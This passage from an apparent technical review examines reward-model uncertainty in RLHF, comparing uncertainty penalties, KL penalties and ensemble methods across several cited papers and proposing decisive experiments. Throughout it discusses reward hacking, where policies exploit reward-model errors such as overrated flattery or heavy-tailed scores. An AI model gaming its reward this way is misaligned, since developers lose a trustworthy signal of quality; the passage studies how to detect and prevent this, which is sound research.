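Penalising rater disagreement is therefore cautious when raters disagree about serious harm, but biased when they disagree about taste or about benefits to a minority, so it makes a poor default. Penalising ignorance makes sense until more data arrive, but raters will still disagree about a contested answer however many labels a developer collects. A better response to contested answers is to find out what divides the raters and give the policy that information. The admissions chatbot, for example, could ask about family income before deciding whether to mention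 the grant.

### Data that would separate the causes

Developers could separate the causes of a 50% prediction by collecting slightly different labels. The table shows what they could expect to see.

| Cause of the 50% | The same rater labels the pair again | Strength of preference | Effect of more labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good responses | Often switches | Slight | Prediction stays near 50% |
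| Careless raters | Often switches | Unreliable | Stays near 50% unless careful raters replace them |
| Groups with opposite tastes | Usually repeats the choice | Often strong, in both directions | Stays near 50% overall but splits by group |
| Ignorance | Could do either | Could be anything | Prediction moves to the real rate |

Labeling the same comparison repeatedly measures how often one response is preferred. Process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution, already train on measured rates of a similar kind. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes how developers have a policy finish a partly written solution N times and count the K attempts that reach the right answer. One success in two attempts and 50 in 100 both give a rate of 50%, but the smaller sample leaves much more ignorance about the true rate.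 If every rate is equally likely beforehand, the standard deviation of the estimate is 22 percentage points after two attempts and 5 after 100. The usual training loss discards this difference because it uses only the ratio K/N, so a preference dataset with repeated labels should record the counts.

Information about the rater helps separate carelessness from taste. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) multiplies the difference in rewards by a number that depends on the rater's characteristics. With a reward difference of 1, a careful rater with a multiplier of 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, and a careless one with a multiplier of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. A negative multiplier means the rater tends to choose the worse response.

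The scale problem returns here, since doubling every multiplier and halving every reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged. They solve it by fixing part of the multiplier in advance, which sets a unit by convention. They can then calculate a confidence interval for the difference between two responses' rewards and test whether that difference is zero. They also choose among n responses by the lower end of each reward's interval, and prove that this rule's shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The theory assumes a linear reward, a starting estimate close to the truth, and one reward function shared by everyone. A single multiplier can't describe low-income students who disagree with other users only about grants.

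Graded choices, such as "slightly better" and "much better", would help distinguish a tie from a case where raters have strong, opposing preferences. Dorka points out that an ordinary binary label treats a response that narrowly loses to an excellent one the same as a terrible response. Absolute ratings also fix the level and scale of the reward, but only if raters use the rating scale the same way. One person's 3 may be another's 4, and without rater identities that difference looks like noise.

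With several ratings for each item, a developer can measure human disagreement separately from model disagreement. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) does this for agents in grid worlds and simulated robots. It measures ignorance with an ensemble of value functions and human disagreement with the spread of ratings from three simulated annotators, then reduces the weight of a reward when either is high. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% compared with nine other methods.

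Singha assumes that reward errors are larger where uncertainty is larger, which fails when all annotators share a bias. Three ratings also give only a very rough estimate of the variance. But the method weights the two kinds of uncertainty separately, as Depeweg and colleagues' method does in control, so a developer could penalise ignorance without penalising answers that annotators disagree about.

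Collecting repeated labels for a whole training set would be too expensive, but collecting them for a sample of pairs would be enough to check an ensemble. With 25 raters per pair, the measured preference rate has a standard error of at most 10 percentage points, and an audit of 200 pairs would need 5,000 labels. The developer could then compare the ensemble's predicted rates with the measured ones and, after allowing for sampling error, check whether the gaps are as large as the members' disagreement implies. If the pairs include responses from the trained policy, the audit also covers the kind of responses the penalty has to work on.

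## Does an uncertainty penalty add anything to staying near the starting policy?

Most RLHF training already includes a KL penalty, which partly protects against overoptimisation because reward models tend to be most reliable on text like that produced by the reference policy. An uncertainty penalty is worth adding only if it does something that a well-chosen KL penalty does not.

### Where distance and uncertainty differ

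The KL penalty for a response depends only on how much more likely training has made it. Suppose the reference policy gives a flattering answer 20% of the time and a correct but unusual answer 0.01% of the time. Raising the flattering answer to 90% makes it 4.5 times as likely, which gives a penalty of 0.15 points per response when β is 0.1. Raising the unusual answer to 90% instead makes it 9,000 times as likely, and the penalty is 0.91 points.

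If the reward model overrates flattery by two points, a penalty of 0.15 for moving away from the starting policy will hardly stop it. The unusual answer gets a penalty six times as large, even if its score is right and annotators have compared hundreds of answers with the same merits. An accurate uncertainty penalty would be larger for flattery than for the unusual answer, but a real one might not be, because ensemble members often agree about flattery.

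The theory of Hahami and colleagues suggests that the uncertainty estimate is almost irrelevant when the KL penalty is strong. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β weights each response by exp(reward/β), so their uncertainty penalty of σ²/(2β) divides a response's weight by exp(σ²/(2β²)). With a variance of 1, that factor is 1.005 when β is 10, 1.65 when β is 1, and about 5 × 10²¹ when β is 0.1. The estimate is therefore most useful to a developer who wants to move far from the reference policy.

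### Rare responses with enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, so enormous values are rare but not negligible.

Their proof constructs a policy that copies the reference policy, except that it gives responses scoring above t with probability c/t. If c is 10, these responses contribute at least 10 to the average score, because each scores more than t. If the reference policy gives such responses with probability p, the KL divergence is roughly (10/t) · log((10/t)/p). The table compares a heavy tail, where p is 1/t³, with a light one, where p is exp(−t).

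| Score threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can keep the extra score while its KL divergence becomes arbitrarily small, so no weight on the KL penalty removes the incentive. If the true reward is light-tailed, it barely changes, because the policy almost always behaves as it did before training.

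This argument alone does not favour an uncertainty estimate, because a chi-squared penalty or a cap on the reward would also stop the same policy. The policy's chi-squared divergence is about 100,000 when t is 1,000 and keeps growing with t. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can distort a task where extreme outcomes matter, such as trading shares, but that is rarely a concern for chat responses.

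Current reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues scored random text and a chat model's responses with open reward models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for text that the larger reward model would score highly. The best text they found scored 1.9 points above average, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would move 13 nats from the chat model and raise the average score by about 0.02 points. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it can't rule out heavy tails.

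Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. But Gao and colleagues found that the true reward fell in their measurements. Kwa and colleagues suspect this is because the errors depend on the quality of the response.

One of their examples shows what such dependence can do. True rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad responses, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2 for responses within one point of average. Under strong optimisation, the highest scores go to middling responses that the model overrates, and the true reward levels off about one point above average. (The paper puts the limit at the average itself, but the winners would come from the top of the middling range.)

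A KL penalty helps little here, because excellent responses are also rare under the starting policy. An uncertainty penalty large enough to offset the reward model's errors on middling responses would rank the excellent ones highest again. This is a better argument for estimating uncertainty than the heavy-tailed case, although it requires an estimate that is high where the errors are.

### Typical responses, or reliable rewards?

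In best-of-n sampling, Yu, Wu and Block subtract a penalty they call caution from the reward model's score. The penalty is a small network's error in predicting the reward model's features. They trained this network only on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's solutions to school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. They put scores and errors on the same scale before combining them.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best number of samples for each rule and then at 512 samples. MATH-500 contains harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning.

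| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

All three rules rank 512 responses and pick the top one, so the standard formula gives them the same KL divergence from the starting policy, about 5.2 nats. The penalty therefore had an effect that KL divergence does not measure. For example, a policy that always gives its most typical answer is far from the starting policy in KL divergence, but its answers are still similar to the reward model's training data.

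On GSM8K, the combined rule beats the reward model by 9.6 points at 512 samples, but by only 3.3 when each uses its best number of samples. The reward model also adds little to the combined rule. Selecting by the penalty alone lowers the GSM8K score by 0.8 points at 512 samples and improves the results on the other two sets. Those improvements would be unexpected if the penalty measured only how far to trust each reward.

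Typicality explains these results better, as one would expect from a network trained without preference labels. In one of the paper's examples, a wrong solution ranked first out of 1,000 under the reward model and 996th after the penalty. That solution also didn't follow the instruction to put the final answer after a row of hash signs. Yu, Wu and Block note that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer but some break the format, and that the penalty filters those out. Part of the accuracy gain may therefore come from formatting.

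Some evidence suggests that the reward model's features matter. At 512 samples and the same penalty weight, accuracy was 81.0% when the small network learned to reproduce those features and 74.9% when it learned to reproduce a random network. But the reward model's features could simply describe the text better. Repeating the test with features from an ordinary language model would show whether training on preferences adds anything. An even simpler control would be to pick the response to which the policy assigns the highest probability.

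The paper's theory does not settle this either, because it assumes that the learned reward is right about every feature found in familiar responses and wrong only about other features, which makes unusual responses unreliable by definition. Under that assumption, ordinary best-of-n loses a fixed share of the achievable reward as n grows, while the share lost by the penalised rule shrinks to zero.

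Yu, Wu and Block also compared their method on GSM8K with three other rules:

- chi-squared selection, which limits how strongly the choice can favour high scorers
- softmax selection, which chooses at random but favours higher scores
- best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples and keeps the best.

Caution held up best as the number of samples grew, and combining it with any of the others was about as stable as using it alone. In the reported results, chi-squared selection prevents the decline but rarely beats ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen number of samples. The comparison with all three rules is shown only as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. It also depends on tuning, because a rule set too strong or too weak would look worse than it is. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) shows that when a reward model has errors, softmax selection works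 best at an intermediate strength for any given number of samples.

### Can staying close make things worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a more conservative starting point leads to more reward hacking later. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three strengths of pull towards the reference policy, then trained each version further against three reward models. Their measure of damage rose from 31 to 43 to 146 as the pull grew stronger.

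The evidence is weak. Three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues propose that conservative training makes responses less varied, but in their derivation entropy rises with conservatism, and the three versions had almost the same entropy, between 0.81 and 0.82. For most of training, the proxy reward had risen less than the true reward, so the gap between them was negative, and the damage measure counts only the moments when the gap was positive. The strength of the later KL penalty also changed with the DPO setting, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the starting point.

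### Tests against a tuned KL penalty

Ono and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison when they tested SignCert-PO against several other methods. The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold model rated above a human-written one. The ensemble method uses three reward models and the mean-minus-disagreement rule from Coste and colleagues. AdvPO estimates uncertainty from the reward model's last layer.

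| Task and policy | KL penalty only | Ensemble penalty | AdvPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.9 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6 | 38.1 | 69.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 89.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.0 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 42.3 | 46.9 | 48.6 |

The ensemble penalty lost to the KL penalty on all four summary tests and won on both instruction tests. The ensemble used smaller reward models to keep the total size comparable, but using three full-sized ones with Pythia 1B gave 5.9%. These results conflict with those of Coste and colleagues, who found that a pessimistic ensemble needed only a weak KL penalty and kept a higher gold score. Most of the ensemble results in the table come from a single run, so the conflict may be partly due to noise. AdvPO did better than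 the ensemble overall, but it clearly lost to the KL penalty in one case.

The timing of the measurement matters at least as much as the method. With Pythia 1B, KL-only training peaked at 55.8% and ended at 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. SignCert-PO therefore leads by 39 points at the end of training, but by only about 6 when each method is measured at its best checkpoint. Finding that checkpoint requires some measure of true quality, so a method that doesn't collapse is still valuable, but a developer who regularly collects human judgements would gain much less from it.

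Ono and colleagues also compared the two methods at equal KL distance. Under the KL penalty alone, the proxy's agreement with the gold model fell towards chance (50%) as the policy moved away from its starting point, while under SignCert-PO it stayed around 60%. The gold reward under the KL penalty alone peaked at a distance of about 100 nats, and that peak was lower than SignCert-PO's final gold reward. This is good evidence that treating responses differently can beat a uniform limit on distance.

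It is less clear that uncertainty about unfamiliar text produced the gain. A version of SignCert-PO that did not use the reward model's features, and only discounted responses with scores close to their group's average, reached 54.3%. Most of the gain over KL-only training therefore came from giving less weight to small differences in score.

SignCert-PO was also tuned more than KL-only training. It was tried with six settings on every model, while KL-only training was tried with only one penalty weight on the larger models. On the two smallest models, KL-only training was tried with six weights, but none was between 0.01 and 0.1, so a better value there may have been missed.

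### What a decisive comparison would need

A decisive experiment would train every policy on the mean score of the same ensemble, so that averaging could not explain any difference between them. One group of policies would have only a KL penalty, and the other would also have the uncertainty penalty. The researchers would try the same number of hyperparameter settings for each group and choose among them using the same small number of human labels, instead of the gold model. New annotators would then judge responses from checkpoints at matched KL distances from the starting policy, over several training runs.

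Two more comparison groups would show what the penalty was measuring. In one, the researchers would shuffle the uncertainty estimates among responses to the same prompt, which keeps the size of the penalties but removes their information about individual responses. In the other, they would replace the estimates with a measure of how typical each response is, computed without preference data. If the real penalty beat only the shuffled one, typicality would explain the benefit, and a developer could get the same benefit from a single reward model with a typicality penalty. An ensemble would be worth using if its penalty also beat the typicality penalty at the same KL distance.

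The researchers should also compare the ensemble's uncertainty penalty with an ordinary KL penalty applied to one larger reward model that takes as much computing power as the whole ensemble. The larger model might be a better use of that computing power if it gives better rewards.
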